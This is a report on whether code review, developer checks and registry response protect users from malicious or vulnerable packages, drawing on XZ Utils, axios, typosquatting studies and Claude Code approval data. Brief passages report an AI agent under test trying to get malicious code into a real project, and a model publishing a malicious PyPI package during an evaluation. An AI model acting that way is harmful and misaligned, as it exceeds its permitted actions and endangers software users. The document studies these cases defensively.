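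Some of these decisions were probably sensible, since a defect may be harmless in practice or take more work to fix than the harm to users would justify. Cases in which nobody reached a decision are more worrying. Charoenwet and colleagues found 58 security concerns in OpenSSL and PHP that people acknowledged but could not agree how to address. In 23 of these cases, the projects accepted the code anyway, with no sign that anyone had dealt with the concern. In one of them, the other participants agreed that a concern about checking certificates was valid, offered several solutions and then merged the change as it stood. An estimate based on the flaws reviewers notice will therefore overstate how many they keep out of the code.

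### Reviewing code written by AI

AI assistants may be making review more important. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of professional software engineers with varying exposure to AI tools, reports that thinking about security appears to shift from writing code to reviewing it. Programmers then have to notice flaws in finished code that they would once have avoided while writing it. The 2022 experiment suggests that people do this badly unless something prompts them to think about security.

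A label stating that AI wrote the code might serve as such a prompt. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. Longer eye jumps from one point to the next suggest skimming, and the jumps were no shorter in the labelled passages, so participants did not appear to read them more thoroughly.

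The files contained deliberate faults, but the researchers did not measure how many of them the participants found. The extra time could still be useful, since Khojah and colleagues cite earlier eye-tracking work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more bugs. But 20 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, so the label does not appear to have worked like an explicit request to look for security problems.

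Beliefs about who wrote the code can also affect which version a reviewer accepts. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes, and let them choose again. Most participants disregarded this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted the bias.

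Both fixes had passed the relevant tests, so a participant who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. Participants also preferred fixes that made clear how they removed the vulnerability. This preference is reasonable, but it could mislead reviewers when a model generates a fluent explanation of a fix that does not work.

AI models may similarly overlook vulnerabilities that they can detect when prompted. When researchers asked models to check their own code for security vulnerabilities in *Broken by Default* (2026), the models flagged 70 of 89 flawed programs.

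The evidence on accidental vulnerabilities favours the scanner view, mainly because it weakens the other two. Programmers reading 160 lines of code found 12% of the flaws when nobody mentioned security, so a person glancing at a whole package before installing it will probably find a far smaller share. The pause view therefore depends on other warning signs, such as a wrong name or address. The crowd view depends on different people noticing different flaws, but reviewers at Chromium OS repeatedly let the same types through, and adding reviewers made no measurable difference. None of these studies tested whether commercial scanners do better. Reviewers who deliberately look for security problems catch about half of the simple ones, and that protection remains whether a person or an agent installs the package.

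## Whether review stops code planted on purpose

Experiments with accidental vulnerabilities test reviewers on code written without intent to deceive. Someone who plants harmful code can choose among three main ways to get it past a project. The attacker may submit a change that a reviewer reads and accepts. The attacker may be a maintainer, or may have won a maintainer's trust, so that nobody independent reads the change closely. Or the attacker may put the code straight into the published package, where the project's reviewers never see it. More careful reading helps only when an honest reviewer sees the harmful lines.

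### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether its maintainers would accept them. They used two false names and did not tell the maintainers about the study. Each patch changed one to four lines and looked like a small repair, but it supplied the missing condition that would turn a dormant weakness in the surrounding code into a vulnerability.

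In April 2021, kernel developers suspected that the university had started again, and the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, investigated. The board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021) covers five patches sent under the two names. Maintainers rejected all three that contained a deliberate flaw. They accepted a fourth that the researchers had also meant to be harmful, but the change was valid because the researchers had misunderstood that part of the kernel. The fifth was a genuine attempt at a fix, sent under a false name by mistake, and the maintainer ignored it because kernel developers already knew that the name was fake. The board concluded that the review process had "worked as intended".

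The University of Minnesota researchers' own account, *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021), is less reassuring. Reviewers rejected all three flawed patches but identified the planted flaw in only one. Maintainers recognised that patch as a change somebody else had sent in before. Linux had accepted the earlier version, then removed it in 2019 because it introduced a vulnerability. In the other two patches, the reviewer objected to other faults and missed the planted one.

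The researchers had an interest in showing that their attack could work, but Mason and colleagues do not contradict them on this point. They write that reviewers found the two patches incorrect but do not specify which fault the reviewers noticed.

The reviewers of both patches suggested how to correct the faults they had found, so a real attacker could have followed the advice and resubmitted the patch with the planted flaw still in it. The researchers stopped at that point, as planned, so nobody knows whether a second round of review would have caught the flaw.

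Three patches are also a small sample. A project that rejected only half of such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight. In *Rethinking the acceptance policy for "trivial" patches*, a discussion among kernel developers, Christian Brauner (2021) wrote that the quality and quantity of review "may be vastly different" from one part of the kernel to another. Few other open source projects have nearly as many reviewers as Linux.

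The board also re-examined 435 earlier changes, nearly all from authors connected with the university. It judged 349 of them correct and found 39 that needed fixing and another 25 that other developers had already fixed or removed. About one in seven of the accepted changes was therefore faulty. That figure leaves out the faulty changes that reviewers turned away, so it doesn't show how often review catches faults. The university said its researchers had not planted any of these faults, but dozens of bad patches had still passed review because they looked like ordinary repairs, as a planted flaw would.

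The second reading found faults that the first had missed, probably because the readers now had a reason to be suspicious. It also took a lot of work. A commenter on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, noted that the board had thanked 85 developers for their help. A project could not give every small repair that much attention.

A more recent attempt also failed when a maintainer refused malicious code that an agent under test had tried to get into a real open source project. The UK AI Security Institute reported the incident, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges it.

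### How an attacker became a maintainer of XZ Utils

Maintainers scrutinize a stranger's patch more than a colleague's. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, explained this to one of the Minnesota researchers in an email that the University of Minnesota later published. When maintainers accept a batch of changes from someone they trust, he wrote, "we don't review their contributions because we trust that they did". He accepted that trusted people make mistakes, but he trusted them to "be around to fix it".

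Trusting contributors who stay around and fix things is a sensible way to handle accidents in a project with about 4,000 contributors a year, since nobody could read everything again. It is a poor way to detect attackers, who can do the same. The person or group that planted a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, in the compression software XZ Utils stayed around and fixed things for more than two years.

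The project's public mailing list and change history show how the attacker gained trust. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in late 2021. XZ Utils then had one main maintainer, Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. In 2022, accounts with little other online activity complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Many investigators suspect that these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

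Two malicious versions followed, one in late February 2024 and one on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024). Andres Freund revealed the attack in a message titled *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He reported that most of the harmful code was in the public source, disguised as compressed files for testing the software, but that the part that activated it was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions use to build their packages.

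Hackaday's conclusion that looking at the repository "doesn't reveal anything amiss" is nearly right. The disguised files were publicly visible, and Freund noticed that the first malicious version did not use them in any test. But to a reviewer, they would have looked like unreadable data with a plausible label, and nothing in the public source activated them. To find the code that did, somebody would have had to compare the release archive with the source.

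The attacker also behaved like a conscientious maintainer by Kroah-Hartman's standard, staying around to fix what went wrong. The hidden code caused crashes on some systems and errors in valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The second malicious version tried to work around these problems, and the attacker discussed the supposed fixes with other developers. Freund took this as a sign that the account's owner was involved, rather than the victim of a break-in.

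Freund found the malicious code in XZ Utils by investigating slow logins, not by reviewing the package. *XZ Backdoor Attack*, an article by the security company Xygeni, describes Freund as a developer of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Over several weeks, Freund noticed that remote logins on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution, were using a lot of processor time and that valgrind was reporting errors. In one measurement, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the malicious version and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund at first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself and published the findings on 29 March.

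By then the first malicious version had been public for about a month, although few Linux distributions had included it outside their test versions. The discovery fits Raymond's original argument better than it fits the slogan about eyeballs, because a user ran the software, saw it misbehave and had the skill to find out why. It also depended on the attacker's mistakes, since Freund would have had no reason to look if the backdoor had been faster and caused no errors.

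Checking who had signed the release would not have helped, because the attacker clearly had the project's signing key, as Liguori (2024) pointed out in a reply to Freund. Trust earned in one project may also carry over to others. Delalande (2024) noted in the same discussion that the attacker had been involved in a recent series of changes to the Linux kernel, and hoped that these would now get extra scrutiny.

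### How much released code anyone has reviewed

The release archives of XZ Utils contained something that the public source did not. Imtiaz and Williams (2022), in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, measured how common this is among popular packages, and how much of the remaining code had passed through review. They built a tool called Depdive, which examines an update in four steps:

1. It downloads the old and new versions of the package from the registry, and finds the points in the public source that the project has labelled with those version numbers.
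2. It compares the published files with the source, and sets aside any file or changed line that the source does not contain.
3. It traces every other changed line to the commit, or recorded set of changes, that introduced it.
4. It looks for signs that someone other than the author reviewed that commit.

The result is a figure for review coverage:

**review coverage = changed lines that someone reviewed ÷ changed lines that trace to the public source**

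Coverage is the share of an update's changed lines in the public source that reviewers approved, so an update with 60 of 100 changed lines approved has 60% coverage. It leaves out any file that is in the published package but missing from the source, because that file has no history to check. An attacker could therefore add a harmful file only to the published package of a fully reviewed update and coverage would stay at 100%, so these files have to be counted separately.

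Imtiaz and Williams took up to ten recent updates from each of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in four registries, mostly as they stood at the end of 2021. The tool could analyse 24,944 updates from 3,214 packages.

| Registry | Updates with a file missing from the source | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no sign of review | Packages with every update fully reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
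| Crates.io (Rust) | 1.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% | 11.9% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 34.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 0.5% |
| PyPI (Python) | 34.3% | 24.3% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 6.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% | 3.4% |
| All four | 20.1% | 11.0% | 36.5% | 9.0% |

The other 52.5% of updates were partly reviewed. Most of the untraceable files probably have innocent explanations. Many npm projects write their code in TypeScript, a related language, and convert it to JavaScript before publishing it. Nearly half of the untraceable files on PyPI were C and C++ header files, usually generated by a program. Others seemed to have been included by accident.

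The 20.1% figure indicates how easily attackers could hide malicious code. It does not measure how often they do, because the study did not look for any. A new untraceable file would stand out on Crates.io, where only about one update in fifty has one, but would be little warning on npm and PyPI, where about one in three does.

The coverage figures could be wrong in either direction. Depdive looked for reviews mainly on GitHub, where these projects keep their code, and missed some done elsewhere. It also analyzed only part of the code in many npm packages, although coverage was just as low in npm updates with no untraceable files. Of the 96 maintainers who replied to a survey, 15 objected that the unreviewed changes in their package affected only things like documentation and configuration. Imtiaz and Williams reply that attackers have used configuration files too, by adding a malicious package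 to the list of dependencies.

In other respects, the method may overcount reviewed commits. About 40% of the commits it counted as reviewed had no recorded review in GitHub's own system. Depdive counted them because one account wrote the change and another accepted it, but the second person may not have read it. The survey still supports the overall finding, since only 12.5% of the maintainers said they always require review.

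Updates tended to have either very high or very low review coverage. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that small groups of maintainers review what outsiders send them but not what they write themselves. Eight of the maintainers who disagreed with the analysis said that they worked alone, so they had nobody to review their code. The Minnesota researchers therefore tested review where it is strongest, on patches from strangers to a project with many experienced reviewers. The XZ attacker became a maintainer, and maintainers' own code often goes unreviewed.

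For more than a third of the updates, the tool found no sign that anyone but the author had looked at the code before release. Whoever installed one of those updates may have been the first person besides the author with a chance to read the code.

### Why a stolen account makes reviewers' skill irrelevant

An attacker who steals the login or key that a maintainer uses to publish does not need anyone to accept a change. The registry takes the upload because it comes from the right account, as happened when an attacker took over a maintainer's account for axios, a popular JavaScript package. The public source stays the same, so there is nothing for a reviewer to read. In a simple formula:

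**share of attacks that review stops = share that pass through review × share of those that reviewers catch**

Suppose that 40 of 100 attempted attacks arrive as proposed changes and the other 60 come through stolen publishing accounts, which bypass review. Reviewers who catch half of the proposed attacks stop 20. Perfect reviewers would stop 40, but the other 60 would still get through. If attackers respond to better review by stealing more accounts, the number of successful attacks may hardly change. If every attack came through a stolen account, even perfect reviewers would stop none.

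AI agents can skip review in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a model opened a PyPI account and published a malicious package without needing a reviewer's approval.

Review could still help against stolen accounts if installers rejected unreviewed code. Imtiaz and Williams designed Depdive with this use in mind. An automatic check would require every changed line to have an author and a separate reviewer, so an upload from a stolen account would fail even if nobody recognised the code as harmful. A provenance attestation could support this check by showing which source a package came from.

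However, most honest updates would also fail the check. In the 2021 sample, an installer that required full review would have refused 89% of updates, including many from careful projects that had left only a small configuration change unreviewed. A thief who also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account could get around the check by opening a second account and using it to approve the change. The check therefore has to establish that the reviewer is a separate person whom the project trusts, which is harder than counting accounts.

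### Attempts that nobody counts

Defenders of review can object that this evidence leaves out deterrence, which they may see as the main benefit. If people expect maintainers to reject harmful code, many will never send it, and studies of submitted patches will miss them. Suppose 100 people consider sending a harmful change to a project. Eighty give up because they expect to fail, and reviewers catch 10 of the 20 who try. A study of the patches would show that reviewers caught only half, although review had kept out 90 of the 100.

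The history of XZ Utils gives this argument some support. The attacker spent more than two years earning trust and kept one part of the backdoor out of the public source. Neither would have been necessary if maintainers accepted anything strangers sent. Review probably made the attack slower and more difficult, though it did not stop it, and that much work must deter some people.

On the other hand, an attacker may lose very little by failing. The Minnesota researchers used free email addresses. After maintainers recognised one of the names as false, the researchers sent another flawed patch under the same name, and a different maintainer reviewed it politely and suggested improvements. A ban deters someone with a reputation to protect far more than someone who can pick another name.

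Attackers who give up on getting code past review may attack another way. If 60 of the 80 in the example steal publishing accounts instead, and all of them succeed, 70 of the original 100 still get harmful code to users. Review has then prevented 30 attacks rather than 90.

After the Minnesota affair, LWN readers argued about a related gap in the evidence. One commenter pointed out that banning an ordinary person for sending bad patches is not news, so the public hears about few of the attempts that review stops. Another replied that an attacker who never published a paper about the patches would most likely never be spotted. Both are probably right, but neither had figures, and nobody knows how many attacks review prevents or misses. Deterrence is therefore a good reason to keep reviewing code, but it does not justify assuming that reviewed code is safe.

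For planted code, the evidence favours the crowd view over the pause view. Anyone who paused before installing the malicious version of XZ Utils would have seen the right name and the usual source. The attack was uncovered by a user who wondered about a half-second delay. This is a single case, and the attacker's mistakes made the attack easier to discover, as they did with LiteLLM. The figures on coverage give the scanner view some support, because a scanner can examine a published package whether or not anyone reviewed its source.

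## What people check before they install or approve

In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 developers who work on popular packages for the programming language Rust. Only 24% said they always or often review the code changes in a package before adding or updating it. A fair test of agents therefore compares them with people who usually have not read the code.

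Even 24% is probably too high for developers in general. The researchers invited only people who had worked with at least five others on these packages, and one in seven replied. People also tend to overstate their good habits in surveys. Some of the reviewing was light. In 44 of the written answers, respondents said they skim the changes, for example by reading the changelog, a summary of what is new in a release. A changelog may not reveal malicious code, because whoever publishes the release can write it.

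Respondents who rarely review gave sensible reasons. Many said that projects have too many dependencies to read, and a few said that malicious code is too rare to justify the effort. Suppose 1 install in 10,000 involves a malicious release, as in the earlier example. Reading for half an hour before each install would take 5,000 hours for every malicious release, and the reader might still miss it.

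### How developers choose packages

Larios Vargas, Aniche and colleagues (2020), in *Selecting Third-Party Libraries*, interviewed 16 practitioners about packages they had recently chosen, then asked 115 others how much each of 26 factors influences their choices. These are some of the results:

| Factor | High influence | No influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maturity and stability | 62% | 0% |
| Usability | 55% | 3% |
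| Documentation | 51% | 1% |
| Licence | 45% | 11% |
| Active maintenance | 44% | 7% |
| Security | 39% | 4% |
| Popularity | 30% | 10% |
| Thorough testing | 11% | 18% |

Nearly everyone gave security some weight, but the survey had no question about how they checked it. Popularity ranked low in the survey, although most of the interviewees brought it up, and it was more prominent in other studies. For *Always Contribute Back*, Wermke, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 25 people from different companies in 2022. Sixteen mentioned downloads, GitHub stars or another measure of popularity, and eight mentioned a good security record. The npm developers surveyed for *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) also looked at downloads and stars, and ranked having no vulnerable dependencies fourth.

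*A Qualitative Study of Dependency Management and Its Security Implications* (Pashchenko, Vu Duc and Massacci, 2020) reports another 25 interviews, which Vu Duc's doctoral thesis, *Towards Understanding and Securing the OSS Supply Chain* (2022), describes in more detail. Only three developers said directly that they considered security when choosing a package, and company policy required all three to do so. Fourteen named GitHub as their main source of information and looked there at things like stars, contributors and recent activity. One developer would "maybe do a quick google" and choose whatever worked for a lot of people.

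Vu Duc found that developers treat an active community almost as a guarantee of security, because they expect it to fix vulnerabilities quickly. An active community is a reasonable sign of how a project will handle accidental flaws. Checking a package's popularity can also expose a lookalike, which may have far fewer downloads than the real one. But popularity doesn't help people detect a malicious release published from a stolen maintainer account, because the release appears under the trusted package's name. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (Peruma, Choy and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind in September 2025, in which someone tricked a maintainer into giving up an npm login and published malicious versions of 18 popular packages.

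Developers also consider who wrote the code. About half of the Rust developers said that contributors' reputations always or often affect how carefully they review a package. However, their knowledge of those contributors was incomplete. Hamer and colleagues showed them the names of other Rust developers. In 736 cases, either the respondent or the named developer had reviewed the other's code, but in 12% of these cases the respondent had never heard of the person.

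People may rely on reputation partly because registries made it the easiest thing to see. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) compared PyPI, npm and RubyGems. All three showed signs of a package's reputation, but none showed its security practices or known problems to help developers choose. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) reports that developers still have no reliable way to tell whether they could audit a package before adopting it. Some packages do not link to their source code.

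Better information would change some choices, though perhaps not many. *What's in a Package?* (2024) asked 110 developers how they would use a count of the security-sensitive operations in each package they were considering. About a quarter said they would let it affect their current choice, and another 20% said they would keep the package they had already chosen but use the information next time. Only 1.4% of the people invited to the survey replied, and they may be less careful in practice than their answers suggest.

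### Companies that inspect packages first

Some organisations do much more. An interviewee in *TrustSECO* (2021), a study of how companies come to trust outside software, said that new packages first go into an isolated area, where staff examine them by hand and with automated tools. Wermke and colleagues found that 16 of their 25 participants worked under some policy for outside code. One company required approval for every package, while another left the decision to the developer. Some policies dealt mainly with licences. Participants most often said that, with unlimited resources, they would audit their dependencies, which suggests that many companies were not doing so.

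When a company keeps a list of approved packages, most of the protection comes from the list, because developers who install from it rely on someone else's earlier check. The list would give the same protection to an agent restricted to it, but not to an agent that can download anything from the public registry or to a developer who ignores the policy.

Checks after the first install are also uneven. Peruma and colleagues surveyed 75 npm package developers, of whom 15 updated or audited their dependencies monthly and 14 never did. Fifty-one had at some point dropped a dependency over security concerns, mostly because its maintainers had abandoned it, left vulnerabilities unfixed or stopped responding. Evidence of such neglect builds up over months and would not expose a newly published malicious release. In the developers' ranking of eight threats to npm packages, lookalike names tied for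 last place. That low ranking is awkward for the pause view, which relies on people noticing such names.

### Installs under the wrong name

In 2016, Tschacher uploaded packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems under misspelled versions of popular package names, then counted the installs. Unlike a survey, which records what people say they do, the experiment recorded what happened when they made a mistake.

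Bagmar and Saraf say the count reached 45,334 in two weeks, but *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (Kaplan and Qian, 2021) describes about 45,000 downloads over several months. That would be about 3,200 installs a day over two weeks, or about 500 a day over three months.

Whichever period is right, the count cannot give the share of mistakes that people caught, because nobody recorded the times they stopped:

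**share caught = times people stopped ÷ (times people stopped + installs that went ahead)**

Tschacher's count would be the same whether people noticed a wrong name and stopped 5,000 times during the experiment, catching about 10% of these mistakes, or 45,000 times, catching about half. The count also differs from the number of people who made a mistake, because one person can install the same package repeatedly and a misspelled name in a project file can trigger installs on many machines.

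Typing errors are especially hard to catch during the pause before installing, because people expect to see the name they meant to type and some misspellings are difficult to spot. One lookalike of urllib3, a Python package for web requests, was missing an "l". The experiment did not test whether people notice an unfamiliar registry address, which may be easier to spot.

People still get package names wrong on a large scale. Python programmers refer to the machine-learning package scikit-learn as "sklearn" in their code, so it is natural to assume that the package has that name too. The package called sklearn on PyPI is only a placeholder that tells people to install scikit-learn instead. Bagmar and Saraf report that it received 1,773,620 downloads in 30 days in June 2026.

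The 1.8 million downloads in a month include downloads by machines, probably many of them, so the figure is not a count of people who made the mistake. Suppose a developer writes the wrong name in a project's list of dependencies, and a server reinstalls them 50 times a day to test the project. That error produces 1,500 downloads a month, and about 1,200 such projects would produce all 1.8 million. The stub's warning may do little good in these cases, because nobody reads the output of a server job that appears to work.

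Bagmar and Saraf also found a misspelling of tqdm, a package that displays progress bars, in more than 960 dependency lists on GitHub. The count includes copies of the same project, so the number of original mistakes is lower. But in each case somebody had the chance to notice the wrong name, and it stayed in the list. Any person or agent that installs from the list repeats the error without typing the name.

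### Packages that nobody chose

Even a careful person usually checks only the package they asked for. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2019 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that someone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Whoever installs a package never types the names of its transitive dependencies, so has no chance to notice a misspelling in them. Reading their code is hardly practical either, because 79 packages would take more than six and a half hours at five minutes each, and a later update could change any of them.

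The number of maintainers matters because an attacker needs only one of their accounts. If each of the 39 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of an account in a given year, and these events were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is:

**1 − 0.999³⁹ ≈ 3.8%**

Someone who thoroughly investigated the maintainer of the package they chose would remove at most one of those 39 risks. Eight of the 25 developers Pashchenko and colleagues interviewed said they had trouble managing their dependencies because so many were transitive. People already scrutinize transitive dependencies very little, so little of that scrutiny is lost when an agent takes over the install.

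### Approving an agent's commands

When an agent does the installing, the harness may still ask a person to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue.

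The 97% figure alone does not prove that. Most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless, and an attentive user should approve them. The share of requests that a user rejects depends on four things:

**share rejected = (share harmful × share of harmful ones rejected) + (share harmless × share of harmless ones rejected)**

Suppose 1 request in 100 is harmful. A careful user rejects every harmful request, plus 2% of the harmless ones because the user would rather the agent did something else. That user rejects 1% + 1.98%, or about 3% of all requests. An inattentive user who rejects 3% at random has the same approval rate but approves 97% of the harmful requests.

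Anthropic compares the 3% rejection rate for commands with a 39% rejection rate for plans, the outlines of proposed work that Claude Code sometimes asks users to approve. The rate for plans shows that users do not automatically accept everything. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the design, while a routine command gives them much less to disagree with, so even careful users would reject plans more often than commands.

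Users' settings are better evidence that they find permission requests tiresome. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which include installs. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. The approval rate excludes commands that ran without a request, so it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked those.

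To measure attention directly, researchers have to include a command they know is dangerous. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring, and approving the command did no harm.

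Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode, which uses an AI classifier to check commands instead of the user, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers also rejected a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

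Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and a developer working on a real project might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. Even if real users caught dangerous commands twice as often as the testers did, they would miss nearly three-quarters of the commands.

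Nearly half of the npm developers surveyed by Peruma and colleagues said that security scans raise too many false alarms, and some described alert fatigue. Repeated false alarms give developers little reason to expect the next warning to matter.

Many Claude Code users now rarely see a permission request. Starting on 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans. Anthropic had earlier listed the standard exceptions for auto mode's classifier, which include installing packages that the project already declares as dependencies. This avoids interruptions during ordinary setup, but it could let through a misspelled name already in the project's list, because the name looks like an intended dependency.

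### How close this comes to a comparison with agents

Three studies offer evidence on how people and agents compare, but none gives both the same installation task, so combining their results can produce only a rough estimate. Anthropic's experiment had people and a machine judge the same commands, but it does not describe the commands as installs, and it compared two ways of supervising an agent rather than a person and an agent doing the same job. Bagmar and Saraf gave realistic installation tasks to agents but not to people. Singla and colleagues compared the dependency versions that agents and people chose in their everyday work on real projects.

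The 13.6% catch rate probably overstates how often people catch malicious installs in general, because the testers saw a command that was clearly dangerous. An install command for a compromised release of a well-known package looks the same as a safe one. Suppose 40 of 100 malicious installs show some warning sign, such as a strange name or address, and the other 60 show none. If people catch 13.6% of the first group and none of the second, they stop between 5 and 6 of the 100. This result is close to the earlier illustration in which the pause works now and then, but it depends on the 40% figure, which is a guess.

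The findings on what people check favour the scanner view. Most developers choose packages by reputation, hardly anyone can inspect the transitive dependencies, and people who approve commands miss most of the dangerous ones. A weaker form of the pause view still holds, because 143 testers did stop, and a person who notices a strange registry address may catch an attack that an agent would miss.

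## Who finds malicious releases, and whether waiting works

People rarely catch a malicious release before they install it, so the harm depends largely on how soon somebody else finds it. Malicious packages once stayed on the registries for months. In March 2026, npm and PyPI dealt with malicious versions of three well-known packages within four hours of their release. If most attacks end that quickly, people and agents could avoid them by waiting a few days before installing a new release.

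### How long malicious packages used to last

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) examined 174 malicious packages that attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between 2015 and 2019. It counted the days from each package's upload to the first advisory that named it as malicious. The median was 67 days, but some packages went unreported for years, which raised the average to 209 days. The longest case, an abandoned npm package that an attacker had taken over, went 1,216 days without a public report.

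One PyPI package in the collection fetched a script for stealing login keys and went unnoticed for a year. PyPI deleted it in December 2019, about two weeks after the attacker published another package that depended on it.

Duan and colleagues combined 312 malicious packages that others had reported with 339 they found by running automated analysis on more than a million packages. They report that 20% of these 651 packages stayed available for over 400 days and had more than 1,000 downloads. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of the 339 new finds, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads each. At the time, the three registries did little or no review of uploads, and most reports came from the community without automation.

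Both studies could measure only packages that somebody had eventually found. Any that remained hidden would have made the average longer.

### Why popular and obscure packages differ

Registries now remove malicious releases much faster in the cases that make the news. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, in which registries pulled several of the best-known malicious releases within hours. In September 2025, the malicious versions of chalk, debug and related npm packages were live for about two hours.

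The table shows how long each stage of the three attacks of March 2026 took. The figures for LiteLLM and telnyx come from PyPI, and those for axios come from the project's timeline, which Openwall reproduces.

| Package | Upload to first report or public warning | From then to removal or quarantine | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| axios | about 40 min | about 2 h 15 min | 2 h 54 min |
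| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |

The detection times of 209 days and three hours come from different mixes of attacks, so they do not establish a trend. The attacks in the table all used new versions of packages already in use, whereas 61% of the packages collected by Ohm and colleagues were lookalikes of other packages. PyPI says that most of its malware still arrives as new packages. GitHub published more than 6,500 advisories about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. A review of 21 famous attacks reveals very little about how long those packages lasted.

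Popular packages have an advantage because so many people install them. A rough formula shows how much difference this makes:

**time for enough installs to produce one user report = installs per report ÷ installs per hour**

PyPI received 13 user reports from about 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions, or roughly one report for every 9,000 downloads. If the usual rate is one in 10,000, the first report would be expected after about 10,000 downloads. The malicious LiteLLM versions had about 47,000 downloads an hour, so they reached that number in 13 minutes. A fake package with 100 installs a day would need 100 days. The first LiteLLM report took 79 minutes, longer than this estimate, because people also need time to work out what has gone wrong.

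Duan and colleagues found some support for this idea when they used records of the internet addresses that computers look up to estimate how far malicious packages had spread. They concluded that a large user base can help get a malicious package removed sooner.

Scanners also have more evidence to use when a popular package changes. They can compare a new version of axios with dozens of earlier ones, but a brand-new package has no history. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) notes in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that the previous axios release came from the project's automated publishing system, while the malicious one came directly from a maintainer's account.

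A malicious package that stays available longer does not necessarily do more harm. A fake package that lasted 209 days at 100 installs a day would have about 21,000 installs, less than a fifth of what LiteLLM's malicious versions had in two and a half hours.

### Axios: six minutes to detect, three hours to remove

The attacker who took over an axios maintainer's account put almost nothing harmful in axios itself. The infected version simply added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, which contained the malware. Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) reports that someone had published a clean version of this package 18 hours earlier, which gave it a harmless history. The attack then unfolded as follows, in universal time:

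| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 23:59 | The attacker publishes the malicious version of plain-crypto-js. |
| 31 March, 00:05 | Socket's scanner flags it as malware. |
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes an infected version of axios. |
| about 01:00 | The attacker infects an older branch of axios. Outsiders post warnings on GitHub, and the attacker deletes them. |
| 01:38 | Another axios maintainer proposes marking the versions as unsafe, and contacts npm. |
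| 01:50 | Elastic Security Labs files an advisory with the project. |
| 03:15 | npm removes the infected axios versions. |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js. |

The 01:50 entry comes from Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic releases detections for the Axios supply chain compromise* (2026). Tafani-Dereeper puts the removal at 03:25 and Trend Micro (2026) at about 03:30.

Socket's scanner had identified the malware 16 minutes before the infected axios version existed. If npm had blocked plain-crypto-js at that point, installing the infected axios would have failed instead of running the malware. npm left plain-crypto-js available for more than three hours after Socket flagged it. People normally download axios about 100 million times a week, or nearly 10,000 times a minute, although lockfiles would have kept many of those downloads on an older version.

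The gap arose because a scanning company does not control the registry. Socket can protect its own customers as soon as it flags a release, but everyone else has to wait for npm to act. Socket's account does not include the time of any report to npm.

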